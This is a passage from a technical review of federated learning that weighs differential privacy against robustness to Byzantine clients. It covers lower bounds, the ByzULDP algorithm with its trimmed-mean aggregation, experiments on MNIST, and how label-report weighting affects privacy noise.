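The middle term is f/d times the first, so it hardly matters when the model has far more parameters than there are attackers. Allouah and colleagues designed an aggregation rule, SMEA, that achieves this, whereas the known bounds for the coordinate-wise and geometric medians have an extra factor of d in the middle term. For strongly convex losses, their algorithm reaches the limit up to a logarithmic factor.

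The comparison reverses for a label report because it has very few entries. In a federation of 10,000 phones with 500 attackers and ten classes, the ratio of attackers to entries, f/d, is 50, so the interaction between privacy and robustness would add far more error than privacy alone. This agrees only roughly with the amplification under randomised response, because the limit ignores constants. Allouah and colleagues also prove the limit only for very strong privacy. With 17 clients and 1,000 examples each, the proof requires ε to be below about 0.016.

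The result is consistent with that of Hopkins and colleagues, who assume a trusted server. Allouah and colleagues say that privacy and robustness help each other when only the published model needs protection, but conflict when clients' data must also be protected from the server.

### Hiding a whole client from everyone but the server

Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, return to the trusted server but require it to hide each client's entire contribution from other clients and outside auditors. They prove that the squared gradient of the honest clients' loss cannot be guaranteed to fall below the order of

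(f/n) · G² + (1 + f/n) · dG² log(1/δ)/(ε²(n − f)²)

The first term is the familiar penalty for robustness, and the second is the penalty for privacy. When a quarter of the clients are Byzantine, the second term is about 2.2 times its value with no Byzantine clients. It can never exceed six times that value, because f is below n/2. Byzantine clients therefore increase the penalty for central privacy only moderately, if these orders of magnitude are a good guide.

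The number of examples per client doesn't appear in the limit. In the worst case, all of a client's examples are identical, so having more of them does not make the client easier to hide.

Their algorithm, ByzULDP, clips each gradient to a maximum length and uses momentum on the clients. The server then moves each client's momentum m_i towards the previous noisy aggregate R, replacing it with βR + (1 − β)m_i. This shrinks the differences between clients to 1 − β times their original size, so hiding any one client's contribution takes less noise. Finally, the server takes a trimmed mean and adds normally distributed noise.

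The trimmed mean needs more noise than a plain average because removing values gives the rest more influence. Under the paper's formula, the noise is about 2.2 times as large when 250 of 1,000 clients are Byzantine, and would be about 23 times as large with eight of 17.

For strongly convex losses, ByzULDP matches the order of the limit, apart from a factor that depends on the shape of the loss. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, a gap remains between ByzULDP and the limit. The proofs assume that gradients have bounded length and that clients send one gradient per round instead of taking several local steps.

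The experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 1,000 clients, each holding images from two classes. A quarter of the clients carried out one of four attacks. Within ByzULDP, only the trimmed mean and centred clipping reached useful accuracy under privacy noise, and the trimmed mean did better. The geometric median, which Erbani and colleagues chose for label reports, fell short because its sensitivity does not shrink as the number of clients grows.

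WoLA could help here because it reduces the gradient dissimilarity G², which appears in both terms of the limit. But ByzULDP sets its noise according to the clipping length, so the noise would shrink only if the server could also clip gradients to a shorter length. WoLA makes this harder by giving rare examples large weights. When four of 17 clients raised a 2% class to 25% of q, an honest client with a 2% share had to weight each example of that class by 12.5. To hide one such example, the client would need roughly 12.5 times as much noise, or would have to clip the weighted gradient and lose part of the correction.

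Privatising the label reports also uses part of the privacy budget. In the simplest accounting, which Guerraoui and colleagues describe, the ε values of successive steps add up, so ε = 1 for the reports and ε = 2 for training give a total of at most 3. The reports count towards this total only once, however many rounds the training takes.
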